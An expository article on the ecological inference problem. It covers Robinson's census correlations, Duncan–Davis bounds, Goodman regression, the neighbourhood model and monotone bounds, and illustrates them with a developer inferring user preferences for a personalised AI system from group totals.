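# Inferring Individual Preferences from Group Statistics: The Ecological Inference Problem and Personalised AI

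## Two inferences: from totals to groups, and from groups to a person

Ecological inference means trying to learn how individuals behave from totals reported for groups or areas. Historians use it to work out who voted for the Nazi party in Weimar Germany, since it is decades too late to survey those voters. American courts use it in voting rights cases, where they must decide whether Black and white citizens vote differently even though ballots are secret. King, Rosen and Tanner (2004), in *Information in Ecological Inference*, describe the usual situation. An election office knows how many people voted in a precinct, the smallest district for which it publishes results. The census gives the precinct's racial make-up, but no record shows how many people of each race voted.

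In *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, King (1997) explains that ecology is the study of living things in their environment, and that since at least the late 1800s researchers have used "ecological" for figures that describe a whole environment, such as a county or a town.

People often use "ecological inference" for two different inferences. Strictly, the term means estimating a group rate, the share of a group's members who have a given preference, from area totals. For example, a company might know that 60% of its users in one city like short answers and that most of its users there are over fifty, and want to know what share of the over-fifties like short answers. The other inference is from a group rate to one person, such as whether a particular 58-year-old likes short answers, given that 70% of users over fifty do.

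An accurate group rate does not show what the 58-year-old wants. Suppose the company asks every user over fifty and finds that exactly 70% want short answers. It no longer needs ecological inference, because it has measured the group rate directly. But three in ten of these users want something else, and the company cannot tell from the rate which ones. Only a rate of 0% or 100% would settle the preference of each member. At any other rate, the company has to learn something about the person to remove the doubt. Errors in the group rate can also carry over to predictions about individuals. If the company had skipped the survey and estimated 70% from city totals when the true rate was 45%, a system that gave short answers to everyone over fifty would be wrong for most of them.

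A developer who wants an AI system to adapt to its users can face either problem, depending on the data. Published surveys often break answers down by age, sex or country, so the developer already has group rates and only needs to infer from the group to the person. Market totals are harder to use. King and colleagues mention marketing researchers who have purchases and demographics only by zip code, and who must first work out which groups made the purchases. *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data* (2025) notes that statistical agencies also generally publish demographic, economic and health data only in aggregate, partly because of limits on what they can collect and partly to protect the privacy of the people in the data.

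### The table with empty cells

The simplest version of the problem has two groups and two preferences. For example, suppose two areas have equal numbers of users. Group A makes up 20% of users in the first area and 80% in the second, and group B makes up the rest. In the first area 40% of users prefer short answers, and in the second 60% do. Each area's data can be set out in a table with a row for each group and a column for each preference. The data give the row and column totals, which statisticians call the margins, but not the four inner cells, which show how many users in each group hold each preference.

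| Share of the area's users | Prefer short answers | Do not | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1, group A | ? | ? | 20% |
| Area 1, group B | ? | ? | 80% |
| Area 1, everyone | 40% | 60% | 100% |
| Area 2, group A | ? | ? | 80% |
| Area 2, group B | ? | ? | 20% |
| Area 2, everyone | 60% | 40% | 100% |

What share of group A prefers short answers, and what share of group B does? If the system's only information about a new user is that they belong to group A, what does that user prefer?

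One exact relation links the cells to the margins. For any one area, write *x* for the share of users who belong to group A and *t* for the share of all users who prefer short answers. Write *a* and *b* for the two group rates in that area, which nobody has observed. If the area has *N* users, group A has *Nx* members there, of whom *Nxa* prefer short answers. Group B has *N*(1 − *x*) members, of whom *N*(1 − *x*)*b* do. Everyone belongs to exactly one group, so these two counts add up to the area's total, *Nt*. Dividing by *N* gives

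*t* = *xa* + (1 − *x*)*b*

This is the accounting identity: an area's overall share is the average of its group rates, weighted by group size. It assumes nothing about how people behave and, as King and colleagues point out, it holds exactly. For the two areas it reads

0.40 = 0.20*a*₁ + 0.80*b*₁

0.60 = 0.80*a*₂ + 0.20*b*₂

That makes two equations with four unknowns. Data from a third area would not by themselves make the equations solvable, since each new area adds one equation and two unknowns. The rate for group A as a whole is 0.2*a*₁ + 0.8*a*₂, because a fifth of its members live in the first area and four fifths in the second. For group B the weights are reversed. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (2026) treats this as a missing data problem, in which each person has both a group and a preference, but reporting only totals obscures how the two are paired.

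If areas with more of group A also have more people who like short answers, it doesn't follow that group A likes them more. William Ogburn and Inez Goltra made this kind of inference in 1919 to estimate how newly enfranchised women in Portland, Oregon, had voted in a set of referenda, and they recognised at the time that it might be wrong. King illustrates the problem with two precincts of equal size. Women cast 40% of the votes in the first precinct, where 40% of voters opposed a measure, and 60% of the votes in the second, where 60% opposed it. Perhaps every woman voted against the measure and every man for it. But the totals would be the same if no women and two thirds of the men opposed it in the first precinct, and a third of the women and all of the men opposed it in the second. In that case, 80% of men and 20% of women opposed it across the two precincts. This could happen if both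 men and women were more radical in the second precinct.

### Robinson and the 1930 census

The problem became widely known in 1950, when *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, by the sociologist William Robinson, compared correlations across areas with correlations across individuals. A correlation is a number from −1 to +1 that measures how closely two things go together. Robinson could calculate both kinds because the 1930 US census had counted illiteracy among people aged ten and over by race and by place of birth, which gave him the inner cells as well as the margins.

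| Correlation with illiteracy | Nine census divisions | States | Individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black | 0.946 | 0.773 | 0.203 |
| Being foreign-born | −0.619 | −0.526 | +0.118 |

Race was a much weaker guide to who could read than the correlation of 0.946 suggests. In Robinson's counts, about 16% of Black people were illiterate, against just under 3% of white people. Although that gap is large, more than four in five Black people could read, and around 61% of all illiterate people were white. For immigrants, the relationship even reverses between divisions and individuals. Divisions with more immigrants had less illiteracy, but nearly 10% of immigrants were illiterate, against about 3% of the native-born.

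In 2011 Manfred te Grotenhuis, Rob Eisinga and S. V. Subramanian reported that Robinson had used the wrong state-level data, and that the state correlation for foreign birth should be about −0.46, not −0.53. The sign still reverses, so the correction does not weaken his argument.

The reversal comes from where immigrants settled. *Geographical Location of Immigrants*, a commentary on a map of the 1910 population, places about 84% of immigrants in the North Atlantic and North Central states and very few in the South. Illiteracy was low in much of that territory. Robinson's tables imply a rate of 2.9% for New England, the Middle Atlantic and the East North Central division combined, and 5.2% for the rest of the country. The immigrants' own rate could not outweigh this difference because, by the accounting identity, raising the immigrant share of a region from 5% to 25% at the national rates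 adds only about 1.4 percentage points to its overall illiteracy. A modest difference in schooling among the native-born majority is enough to cancel that increase and reverse the slope.

With race, sorting had the opposite effect and exaggerated a real difference. Robinson printed the full counts for four divisions, none of them in the South, where about 4% of Black residents were illiterate. Subtracting those counts from the national totals gives a rate of about 19% for the other five divisions, which include the whole South. The white rate was similar in both groups of divisions, at 2.7% in the four and 2.9% in the five. The places with many Black residents were also places where Black residents had been denied schooling, and both facts raised overall illiteracy there. When a group's rate varies with the make-up of the area its members live in, the variation is called a contextual effect,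 and it causes much of the error in ecological inference.

Subramanian, Jones and colleagues (2009), in *Revisiting Robinson*, examined this using the same census and a model that separates differences between people from differences between states. The states' racial make-up and numbers of immigrants could not account for the variation in illiteracy among them. Jim Crow education laws, which segregated schools, had strong effects, above all on Black illiteracy. Once the model allowed for state differences, the link between race and illiteracy among individuals weakened considerably. Part of Robinson's individual figure of 0.203 therefore reflected differences between states and their laws, which complicates the usual lesson drawn from his paper, that the individual figure is true and the area figure an illusion. Subramanian and colleagues call the neglect of such differences the "individualistic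 fallacy".

Sorting explains the signs. The sheer size of the area correlations owes a lot to averaging, which cancels out the differences among neighbours and keeps only the differences between places. Robinson expressed the relation in a formula that one can rearrange as

*r* = *η*ₓ*η*ᵧ*r*ₑ + √(1 − *η*ₓ²) √(1 − *η*ᵧ²) *r*w

*r* is the correlation across all individuals, *r*ₑ the correlation across areas and *r*w the average correlation among people within the same area. *η*ₓ² and *η*ᵧ² are the shares of each trait's variation that lie between areas. If a tenth of the variation in both traits lies between areas, then *η*ₓ*η*ᵧ is 0.1, and even a perfect area correlation contributes only 0.1 to *r*. The rest depends on *r*w, which cannot be calculated from the margins.

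Robinson also argued that area correlations should normally be larger than individual ones, reasoning that the correlation within fairly uniform areas is "certainly not larger" than in the whole population. His immigrant data don't follow this rule. The correlation was negative between divisions but 0.118 overall, which is possible only if the correlation within divisions was higher than 0.118. His main conclusion doesn't need the rule, and the counterexample if anything supports it by showing that the two levels can differ in either direction.

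The correlation also depends on which areas are used. Robinson's correlations grew when he replaced the states with the nine larger divisions, and other choices of area can change a correlation much more. In *A Unified Theory of Scale*, Huang (2026) simulated two variables with a fine-scale correlation of +0.35 and grouped the same 400 small units into 20 connected zones in different ways. One grouping into compact zones gave +0.66. A computer search for awkward boundaries gave −0.95, and other groupings reached +1.00. Those extremes came from boundaries that were drawn using the data, which census offices do not do, and Huang also proves that the result stays within much tighter limits when boundaries are fixed independently of the data. This is some comfort to someone who receives ready-made postcode figures, but a different set of postcodes could still have produced a different correlation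 from the same people.

### What "ecological fallacy" refers to

Robinson concluded that area correlations cannot stand in for individual ones. According to King, whole lines of research on aggregate data then declined as scholars moved to surveys, while statisticians began looking for a method that would work. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* reports that some practitioners still refuse to draw any inference from aggregate data, which is stricter than Robinson's result requires. He showed that one shortcut fails, but did not settle how much can be learned about the cells from the margins using the accounting identity. The margins do at least rule out some values for the cells.

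Some later accounts credit Robinson with the phrase "ecological fallacy", but his article never uses the word "fallacy". Credit usually goes to Hanan Selvin, who wrote in 1958 about Émile Durkheim's study of suicide. The idea predates both men's work. Gelman (2011), in *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics*, quotes a passage by Lawrence Hubert and Howard Wainer that credits Selvin with the label and mentions a 1939 article by the psychologist E. L. Thorndike. The title of Thorndike's article already uses the word "fallacy" for imputing group correlations to individuals.

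Strictly, the ecological fallacy is assuming that a relationship found across areas or groups also holds across individuals, as someone might on reading Robinson's correlation of 0.946. Many people also use the term for assuming that one person has a trait of their group. *Appendix F*, from a university textbook on social research, covers both uses. It illustrates the second with the inference that Sally must like *Star Wars* because most people do, and describes this error as easy to spot. It describes the first error as trickier.

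Courts can also confuse the two inferences. After the 2004 election for governor of Washington state, the losing side showed that some people had voted illegally. Nobody could know how those people had voted, so two professors divided the illegal votes in each precinct between the candidates in proportion to the precinct's overall vote. On that count the loser, Dino Rossi, would have won. The judge rejected the method because, according to an extract in O'Reilly's *The Ecological Fallacy*, the professors had made "inferences about a particular individual's voting behavior" from the average behaviour of groups. Strictly speaking, they needed only a group rate, the split among illegal voters as a whole, and they had assumed without evidence that it matched the split among everyone else in the precinct. An expert witness, Christopher Adolph, compared this to working out the baseball player Ichiro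 Suzuki's batting average from that of the whole Seattle Mariners team.

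## Calculating the range the totals allow

Even without the professors' assumption, the precinct totals in the Washington case limit how the illegal votes could have split. In 1953, three years after Robinson's article, the sociologists Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis showed how to calculate such limits. The Duncan–Davis bounds are the lowest and highest group rates consistent with the totals, and they require no assumption about how people behave.

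Suppose each area in the running example has 1,000 users. Area 2 then has 800 members of group A and 200 of group B, and 600 of its users prefer short answers. At most 600 members of group A can prefer them, since only 600 users do. At least 400 must, because group B's 200 members can account for at most 200 of the 600. So group A's rate in area 2 lies between 50% and 75%.

In area 1, group A has only 200 members, and all of them could be among the 400 users who prefer short answers. But those 400 users could also all belong to group B, which has 800 members there. By the same reasoning as before, group A's rate could be anything from 0 to 100%.

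The accounting identity, *t* = *xa* + (1 − *x*)*b*, gives a formula for any area. Solving it for group A's rate gives

*a* = (*t* − (1 − *x*)*b*) / *x*

The higher the rate in group B, the lower the rate in group A. The largest possible *a* therefore comes with *b* = 0, which gives *t*/*x*, and the smallest comes with *b* = 1, which gives (*t* − (1 − *x*))/*x*. Either figure can be an impossible rate: in area 1, *t*/*x* is 2, or 200%. Cutting off everything below 0 and above 1 leaves

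max(0, (*t* − (1 − *x*))/*x*) ≤ *a* ≤ min(1, *t*/*x*)

where "max" means the larger of the two figures and "min" the smaller. Swapping *x* and 1 − *x* gives the bounds for group B. The R package seine has a function that does this for every area in a dataset, and seine's *Local estimates for ecological inference* describes the results as "guaranteed-valid". The guarantee does depend on accurate totals, and on both totals describing the same people.

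### Adding up the areas

To find the lowest possible rate for group A as a whole, add up the smallest number of its members who could prefer short answers in each area, then divide by the group's total membership. The highest possible rate comes from the largest numbers. If area *i* has *N*ᵢ users, the two ends are

lowest: Σ *N*ᵢ max(0, *t*ᵢ − (1 − *x*ᵢ)) / Σ *N*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

highest: Σ *N*ᵢ min(*t*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ) / Σ *N*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

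In the example, group A's smallest possible numbers are 0 in area 1 and 400 in area 2, which add up to 400. Its largest are 200 and 600, which add up to 800. The group has 1,000 members altogether, so its rate lies between 40% and 80%.

| | Group A's rate | Group B's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Area 1 | 0–100% | 25–50% |
| Area 2 | 50–75% | 0–100% |
| Both areas together | 40–80% | 20–60% |

Half of all 2,000 users prefer short answers and the groups are equal in size, so the two groups' overall rates must sum to 100%. If group A's rate is 40%, group B's is 60%, and if group A's is 80%, group B's is 20%. The gap, A minus B, ranges from −20 to +60 percentage points. The totals therefore don't determine which group likes short answers more, even though short answers are more popular in the area with more of group A.

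The figures for single areas can be more useful than the overall ones. In area 2, at least half of group A must prefer short answers, so a company choosing one default for group A there could pick short answers. The overall figures don't guarantee that short answers would suit at least half of group A as a whole.

Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Monotone Ecological Inference* that the summed bounds are sharp, meaning that for every value inside the range, some set of individual preferences would produce the same totals. Narrowing the range therefore requires more data or an added assumption. They warn that the range is often wide. When they applied the bounds to county figures on Covid-19 vaccination in the United States, they could not rule out equal rates among Republicans and Democrats until they added assumptions about the direction of the differences.

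The range can be wide even when the pattern across areas is strong. Huang gives an example with three areas of equal size. In terms of the running example, group A makes up 20%, 50% and 80% of their users, and 30%, 50% and 70% of users prefer short answers. The three points lie exactly on a rising line, so the correlation across areas is +1. Yet the correlation across individuals could be anything from −0.33 to +0.87. Most of this uncertainty comes from the middle area. Half of its users are in group A and half prefer short answers, so the users who prefer short answers could be all of group A, all of group B or any mixture of the two.

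Having more users in each area would not narrow the range. In *Cross-Level/Ecological Inference*, Tam Cho and Manski (2008) stress that the problem is the kind of data, not the amount. If a company grew from a thousand users in each area to a million, with the same percentages, the range for group A's rate would still be 40% to 80%.

Splitting the same users into smaller areas can narrow the bounds. If the company had released only merged figures for its two areas, the totals would show only that half the users belong to group A and half prefer short answers. Group A's rate could then be anything from 0 to 100%. The separate totals rule out more than half of that range. Smaller areas never widen the bounds, because any set of individual preferences that fits the detailed totals also fits the merged ones. How much they narrow the bounds depends on whether the split separates the groups. If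 two halves had the same mix of groups and the same share of users preferring short answers, splitting them would not change the bounds.

Tam Cho and Manski consider even wide bounds useful, because researchers who disagree about which assumptions are reasonable can still agree on the bounds, and because the width shows how much a more precise estimate depends on assumptions. Suppose the totals show only that between 40% and 80% of group A prefers short answers. If an analyst reports a figure of 72%, the added precision comes from the analyst's assumptions.

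### Small groups of users

Bounds are tight for a group that makes up nearly all of an area. Suppose 95% of an area's users belong to one group and 70% of all users there prefer short answers. The majority's rate is at least (0.70 − 0.05)/0.95, or about 68%, and at most 0.70/0.95, or about 74%. The range is narrow because the other 5% of users can contribute at most five percentage points to the overall share. Their own rate could be anything from 0 to 100%.

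For a group that makes up a share *x* of an area's users, the width of the range is the smallest of *x*, 1 − *x*, *t* and 1 − *t*, divided by *x*, where *t* is the share of all the area's users who hold the preference. When the group is smaller than both the number of people who hold the preference and the number who don't, *x* is the smallest of the four, so the width is 1 and the totals don't narrow the range. For a group with 5% of the users, the totals narrow the range only when fewer than 5% or more than 95% of all users hold the preference. If 98% of users prefer short answers, for instance, at least 60% of the group must, because everyone else could account for only 95 of the 98 percentage points.

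Duncan and Davis's example, which Tam Cho and Manski reproduce, shows the same contrast. In Chicago in 1940, 409,853 women had jobs, of whom 33,674 worked in domestic service and 27,601 were not white. Even if all the employed non-white women had been domestic workers, the other 6,073 domestic workers must have been white. So between 1.6% and 8.8% of employed white women worked in domestic service, a range narrow enough for many purposes. For employed non-white women, the range was 0 to 100%. The upper limit was 100% because there were more domestic workers than employed non-white women.

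The illegal voters in Washington were a small group of the same kind. Suppose a precinct had 500 voters, five of them illegal. If each candidate received at least five votes, the precinct's totals are consistent with all five illegal votes going to either candidate. The professors' method produced a definite split in each precinct, but that precision did not come from the election returns.

Market totals usually leave a developer with a range of 0 to 100% for a small group of users. Adding more markets does not help if the group is a small minority in all of them, because each market's range is 0 to 100% and so is the average of those ranges. The range narrows when many of the group's members live mostly among their own group. Suppose half of them live in an area where they make up 90% of users, and 70% of all users there prefer short answers. The rate for that half lies between 67% and 78%.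 Even if the rate for the other half could be anywhere from 0 to 100%, the rate for the whole group must be between 33% and 89%. That range is still too wide to choose a default. The narrowing comes entirely from the half who live mostly among their own group, and the other half may want something different, so their wide range has to stay in the calculation.

This makes small groups easy to misjudge. The overall share in a market mostly reflects its majority, so a system that uses that share to serve everyone will be roughly right about how common the preference is in the majority. But the totals could be the same even if the minority wanted the opposite.

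### More groups, answers and traits

Real data usually have more than two groups and more than two possible answers. The same formula still works for one group and one answer if you combine all the other groups into one group and all the other answers into one answer. Suppose group A makes up 80% of an area, where 50% of users prefer short answers, 30% medium and 20% long. The share of group A that prefers short answers is between 37.5% and 62.5%. The range is 12.5% to 37.5% for medium answers and 0 to 25% for long ones.

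Group A's three rates must sum to 100%, so some combinations of values from these three ranges are impossible. The upper ends sum to 125%, for example, and the lower ends to only 50%. With several groups, the rates must also average out to the area's overall shares. The set of possible combinations is therefore smaller than the separate ranges suggest, and harder to calculate.

Philip Cross and Charles Manski worked out the general case in 2002. Their result also covers answers on a scale, such as the number of words a user would like. According to Tam Cho and Manski, the possible combinations of group averages form a region with a finite number of corners. Each order of the groups gives a corner when all the answers in an area are ranked from lowest to highest and the first group is assigned the lowest answers, the second group the next lowest, and so on. For example, suppose ten users want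 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100 words, and two of them belong to group A and the other eight to group B. If group A's users want the fewest words, its average is 15 words and group B's is 65. If they want the most, the averages are 95 and 45. The small group's average can again vary far more than the large group's, by 80 words against 20.

Cross and Manski's method requires totals for each combination of traits, such as the number of women over fifty in each area, but statistical agencies often publish only separate totals for age and sex. Moon (2025), in *Partial Identification of Individual-Level Parameters Using Aggregate Data in a Nonparametric Model*, extends the bounds to such data, where the size of the combined group is unknown. For example, if 60% of an area's users are over fifty and 70% are women, then women over fifty could be anywhere from 30% to 60% of users. Suppose 80% of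 all users prefer short answers. If women over fifty are 60% of users, at least 67% of them prefer short answers. If they are only 30% of users, the minimum drops to 33%. Both shares are consistent with the totals, so the lower bound is 33%.

When there are several areas, the size of the combined group in each area affects both the group's possible rate there and how much that area counts towards the group's overall rate. Moon's method searches over sizes and rates together, because calculating their extremes separately and then combining them could give a wider range than necessary.

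Moon tried the method on exam results for Rhode Island pupils in grades 3 to 8 in spring 2019. The state's figures give pass rates and separate totals for race, economic disadvantage and whether pupils were still learning English. Moon asked how much pass rates differed between white and non-white pupils who were alike in the other two respects. For six of the eight gaps calculated across mathematics and English, the bounds ran from −100 to +100 percentage points, so they ruled nothing out. Among pupils who were neither disadvantaged nor learning English, the gap in mathematics could be anything from −97 to +90 points.

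Plausible extra assumptions made little difference. For both exams, Moon assumed that disadvantaged pupils pass less often than otherwise similar pupils in the same county. For the English exam, Moon also assumed this of pupils still learning English. Every range still spanned at least 174 points and included zero. A much stronger assumption, that each type of pupil passes at the same rate in every county, could be ruled out because no set of pass rates that met it fitted the county totals.

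The bounds were wide partly because Moon merged school districts into four counties to keep the computation manageable. District figures might have given tighter bounds. But a developer who tries to learn about "women over fifty with a degree" from separate city totals for age, sex and education faces the same double uncertainty, and each added trait makes the group smaller and its size less certain.

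Totals can settle the sign of a gap like these when the groups live largely apart and the areas differ sharply, although they did not settle it in Rhode Island. Suppose group A makes up 95% of one area and 5% of another of equal size, and the areas' overall rates are 90% and 10%. The Duncan–Davis bounds then put group A's rate between 85% and 95% and group B's between 5% and 15%. Moon also argues that, without further assumptions, totals can never settle the sign, because every type of pupil in a county might pass at the county's overall rate. That would make the gap zero within a single county, but across a state, two groups who live in different counties could still have different overall rates.

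All these ranges are calculated as if the totals were exact. If some of the totals come from a survey, sampling error widens the range. Moon suggests putting a margin of error around every figure, with the margins wide enough to all hold at once, and then reporting the widest bounds that any figures within those margins allow. Moon didn't do this for the exam data, where the ranges were already too wide to be useful.

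### Allowing a straight-line contextual effect

Bounds with no assumptions are often too wide, and methods that give a single figure, such as Goodman regression, need assumptions that are often false. Goodman regression assumes that a group's average rate does not depend on how large the group is in an area. Jiang, King and colleagues (2019), in *Ecological Regression with Partial Identification*, replace this with a weaker assumption and report a range instead of a single figure. They let each group's average rate rise or fall with the make-up of the area, as long as it follows a straight line. In areas where group A's share is *x*, the average rates are

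group A: *c* + *dx*

group B: *f* + *gx*

Individual areas can lie well above or below these lines, because the assumption is only about averages across areas with the same make-up. It would fail if, for example, a group's rate changed little until the group reached half the population and then rose steeply.

Putting the two lines into the accounting identity shows how an area's overall share should vary with *x*, on average:

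*t* = *f* + (*c* − *f* + *g*)*x* + (*d* − *g*)*x*²

An analyst can fit this curve to the totals if the areas have at least three different values of *x*. The fit gives three numbers: *f*, *c* − *f* + *g*, and *d* − *g*. But there are four unknowns, so one remains free. If the analyst knew *g*, the slope of group B's line, they could calculate the other three.

Jiang and colleagues use the Duncan–Davis bounds to limit *g*. Each area's totals give a range for group B's rate, and a line that passes outside the average range at any value of *x* cannot be right. In an earlier version of the paper, Jiang, King and colleagues (2018) worked out what happens when every area has the same overall share and group A's share is spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If the overall share is 70%, group B's line must start at 70%, because everyone in an area with no members of group A belongs to group B. The line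 cannot rise more than 30 points by the time *x* reaches 100%, or it would pass 100%. It also cannot fall more than 30 points, because a steeper line would drop below group B's lower bound as soon as *x* rose above 0. Their formulas then put group A's overall rate between 60% and 80%, compared with between 49% and 91% from the Duncan–Davis bounds alone.

The published study tested the method on 8,430 datasets with two groups and two outcomes, in which the true group rates were known. The data came from several sources, including census and mortality records. Of these datasets, 88% passed the study's proposed check for when to use the method. In those, the new ranges were on average about 44% narrower than the Duncan–Davis bounds, and about 99% of them contained the true rate for the whole district. For the other 12%, the method falls back on the Duncan–Davis bounds.

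This is a good record, based on far more data than the dozen or so datasets earlier researchers had for such tests. But the narrower ranges missed the true rate in about 1% of roughly 7,400 datasets, whereas arithmetic guarantees that the Duncan–Davis bounds contain it whenever the totals are accurate. The narrower ranges might miss more often on a new subject, such as preferences about how an AI system should answer, if it follows straight lines less closely than literacy or mortality does.

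The method's failures can sometimes be detected. In the appendix to the 2019 paper, Jiang and colleagues prove that the range implied by the straight lines must overlap the Duncan–Davis bounds if the assumption is true and there are enough areas. If the two do not overlap, either the assumption is wrong or there are too few areas. An overlap is weaker evidence, since it can also occur when the assumption is false.

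The limits on *g* are tighter when group shares vary more among areas, so they help least with small groups. Suppose again that 70% of users in every area prefer short answers, but group A's share is spread evenly between 0 and 10%. No area has a high share of group A, so the totals only loosely limit the slopes of the lines. Group B's line could have any slope from a fall of 30 points to a rise of 70 points per full unit of *x*, and group A's overall rate could be anything from about 5% to 98%.

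## Adding assumptions to get a single estimate

Any of several assumptions about how group rates vary from area to area would narrow group A's range of 40% to 80% to a single figure. Different assumptions can fit the same totals equally well and still give different figures, so trusting any one estimate requires a reason to trust its assumption.

### Goodman regression

The oldest method for getting a single figure appeared in 1953, in the pages just before Duncan and Davis's article on bounds. The statistician Leo Goodman noticed what happens to the accounting identity if group rates have nothing to do with the make-up of the area. Suppose group A's rate averages *a* across areas, whatever its share of the users there, and group B's averages *b*. Then an area's overall share is, on average,

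*t* = *b* + (*a* − *b*)*x*

This is a straight line whose height is *b* where nobody belongs to group A and *a* where everybody does. An analyst plots each area's overall share against group A's share, fits a line and reads *b* and *a* off its two ends. With many areas, analysts usually fit the least-squares line, which minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points.

The running example has only two points. The overall share rises from 40% to 60% as group A's share rises from 20% to 80%. Extending the line through these points to 0% and 100% group A gives rates of 33% for group B and 67% for group A. These rates reproduce the totals exactly. A fifth of 67% plus four fifths of 33% is 40%, and with the weights reversed the sum is 60%.

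The line depends on the constancy assumption, which allows group A's rate to differ between areas as long as the differences are unrelated to the group's share. In *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference*, Shiro Kuriwaki and Cory McCartan call this assumption "coarsening completely at random", where coarsening means replacing individual records with totals. Their version also requires that the average rate not depend on the number of people in the area. They note that Goodman himself warned against taking constancy for granted.

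To see what happens when it fails, suppose the true rates in the running example are these:

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1 | 48% | 38% | 40% |
| Area 2 | 62% | 52% | 60% |
| Both areas together | 59% | 41% | 50% |

In each area, the preference for short answers is 10 points higher in group A than in group B. It is also 14 points higher in area 2 for both groups, perhaps because more people there read on their phones. The true overall gap between the groups is about 18 points, but Goodman regression estimates it at 33. It attributes the whole difference between the areas to group membership, because the constancy assumption allows no other explanation.

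Elzayn and colleagues give an exact formula for this error:

Goodman's gap − true gap = *δ*w / Var(*x*)

Var(*x*) is the variance of group A's share across areas. *δ*w measures how much preferences within the same group vary with group A's share. It is positive if members of the same group tend to like short answers more where group A is larger. Here *δ*w is about 0.0134 and Var(*x*) is 0.09, which gives an error of 15 points. The formula also shows that Goodman regression can get the gap right when constancy is false, if the contextual effects in the two groups cancel out. But a small contextual effect can cause a large error if group shares barely vary, because the denominator, Var(*x*), is then close to zero. Estimates of how differently men and women vote are unstable for a related reason, since nearly every precinct is about half women.

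Estimates are again least accurate for small groups. Ansolabehere and Rivers (1995), in *Bias in Ecological Regression*, prove that when areas are weighted by size, the errors for the two groups always have opposite signs and the smaller group's error is larger. The two estimates, weighted by group size, must average to the known overall share, so if group A makes up 10% of users and the estimate for group B is 2 points too low, the estimate for group A is 18 points too high.

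The ends of the line can fall outside the range of 0 to 100%. One regression on votes in Los Angeles County estimated a candidate's support among Hispanic voters at 231%. An impossible estimate does not prove that constancy is false, since Kuriwaki and McCartan point out that chance variation can also push an estimate out of range when few areas lie near the end of the line. Constancy can also fail when the estimate is plausible. The 67% in the running example would be 7 points too high if the rates in the table were the real ones.

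### The neighbourhood model

The 231% figure comes from *Ecological Regression and Voting Rights*, by Freedman, Klein and colleagues (1990), who had advised the law firm defending Los Angeles County in a voting rights case. The plaintiffs argued that the county had drawn its districts to split the Hispanic community. Under a 1986 Supreme Court ruling, they had to show that Hispanic voters tended to support the same candidates and that other voters usually defeated those candidates. Their experts relied on Goodman regression.

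Freedman and colleagues challenged the constancy assumption with data on the people in each area. Hispanic registrants were more likely to be Democrats in more heavily Hispanic precincts. The trend line rose from 54% in precincts with almost no Hispanic registrants to 90% in entirely Hispanic ones. Among Hispanic citizens of voting age, the share who had finished high school fell from 70% to 24% over the same range. Party and education are both correlated with how people vote, so it was hard to believe that Hispanic voters in all these places voted alike.

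To show how much the assumption mattered, they proposed the opposite one in the neighbourhood model, which assumes that the groups within an area have the same rate and that rates vary freely between areas. The reasoning is that neighbours tend to have similar incomes, schooling and housing, and so similar opinions.

The analyst assigns each area's overall share to every group in it, then averages across areas for each group, weighting each area by the number of the group's members who live there. In the running example, a fifth of group A lives where 40% prefer short answers and four fifths live where 60% do, so the estimated rate is 56% for group A, and it is 44% for group B. These estimates also fit the totals exactly, but the gap between the groups is 12 points, compared with 33 under Goodman regression.

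Freedman and colleagues compare the two models in a precinct of 50 Hispanic registrants and 450 others, where a Hispanic candidate for sheriff, Feliciano, received 40 votes. The neighbourhood model assigns 4 of those votes to Hispanic registrants, because they are a tenth of the total. The county-wide Goodman regression assigns 9.2 votes to Hispanic registrants and 33.3 to the others. These add up to 42.5 rather than 40 because the precinct lies slightly below the regression line. Across the county's elections, the regression implied that Hispanic and other voters were sharply divided, while the neighbourhood model implied that they mostly agreed. Freedman and colleagues preferred the neighbourhood model, but they conceded that precinct totals could not seriously test either model, and recommended surveys.

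The neighbourhood model cannot give an impossible rate, and its estimates always lie within the Duncan–Davis bounds. But if groups do differ within areas, it misses that part of the difference. With the rates supposed above, its gap is 6 points too small. Elzayn and colleagues prove that the two methods are tied together by

neighbourhood gap = *γ* × Goodman's gap

where *γ* is the share of the variation in group membership that lies between areas, the same quantity as *η*ₓ² in Robinson's formula. In the running example *γ* is 0.36, and 0.36 times 33 is 12. Since *γ* is below 1 whenever any area is mixed, the neighbourhood model always gives the smaller gap. An expert who wants to show that two groups are divided and one who wants to show that they agree can therefore each choose a method in advance.

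The estimates also depend on where the boundaries lie. If the company merged its two areas, the model would give both groups a rate of 50%. If groups have equal rates within every precinct but live in different precincts, they will generally have different rates within the county, so the assumption can usually hold for only one set of boundaries. If a system that adapts to its users relied on this assumption and already had a user's area, adding the user's group would not change its estimate of that user's preference.

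### Assuming only the direction of differences

Goodman regression requires contextual effects to average out to zero, and the neighbourhood model requires the same of differences between groups in the same area. An analyst may doubt both assumptions but still have a good idea of the direction of each difference. Elzayn and colleagues' method, monotone ecological inference, turns such beliefs into a range.

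The analyst can assume the sign of either *δ*w or *δ*ʙ. The sign of *δ*w shows whether members of the same group like short answers more where group A is larger. The sign of *δ*ʙ shows whether group A likes short answers more than group B among people in the same area. Both are averages, so the pattern may be reversed in individual areas.

Each sign turns one of the single estimates into a limit on the true gap between A and B. If *δ*w is positive, Goodman regression has overstated the gap, so the true gap is at most 33 points. If *δ*ʙ is positive, the neighbourhood model has left out a real difference in group A's favour, so the true gap is at least 12 points. The Duncan–Davis bounds supply whichever limit is missing.

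| Assumption | Group A's rate | Group B's rate | Gap, A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40–80% | 20–60% | −20 to +60 |
| Constancy (Goodman) | 67% | 33% | +33 |
| Equal rates within areas (neighbourhood) | 56% | 44% | +12 |
| *δ*w positive | 40–67% | 33–60% | −20 to +33 |
| *δ*ʙ positive | 56–80% | 20–44% | +12 to +60 |
| Both positive | 56–67% | 33–44% | +12 to +33 |

If the two signs are opposite, the gap lies outside the range between the two estimates. If group A likes short answers more within areas but each group likes them less where group A is larger, the gap is between 33 and 60 points. With both signs reversed, it is between −20 and 12 points. The totals rule out two negative signs, because the gap would then have to be both at least 33 points and at most 12.

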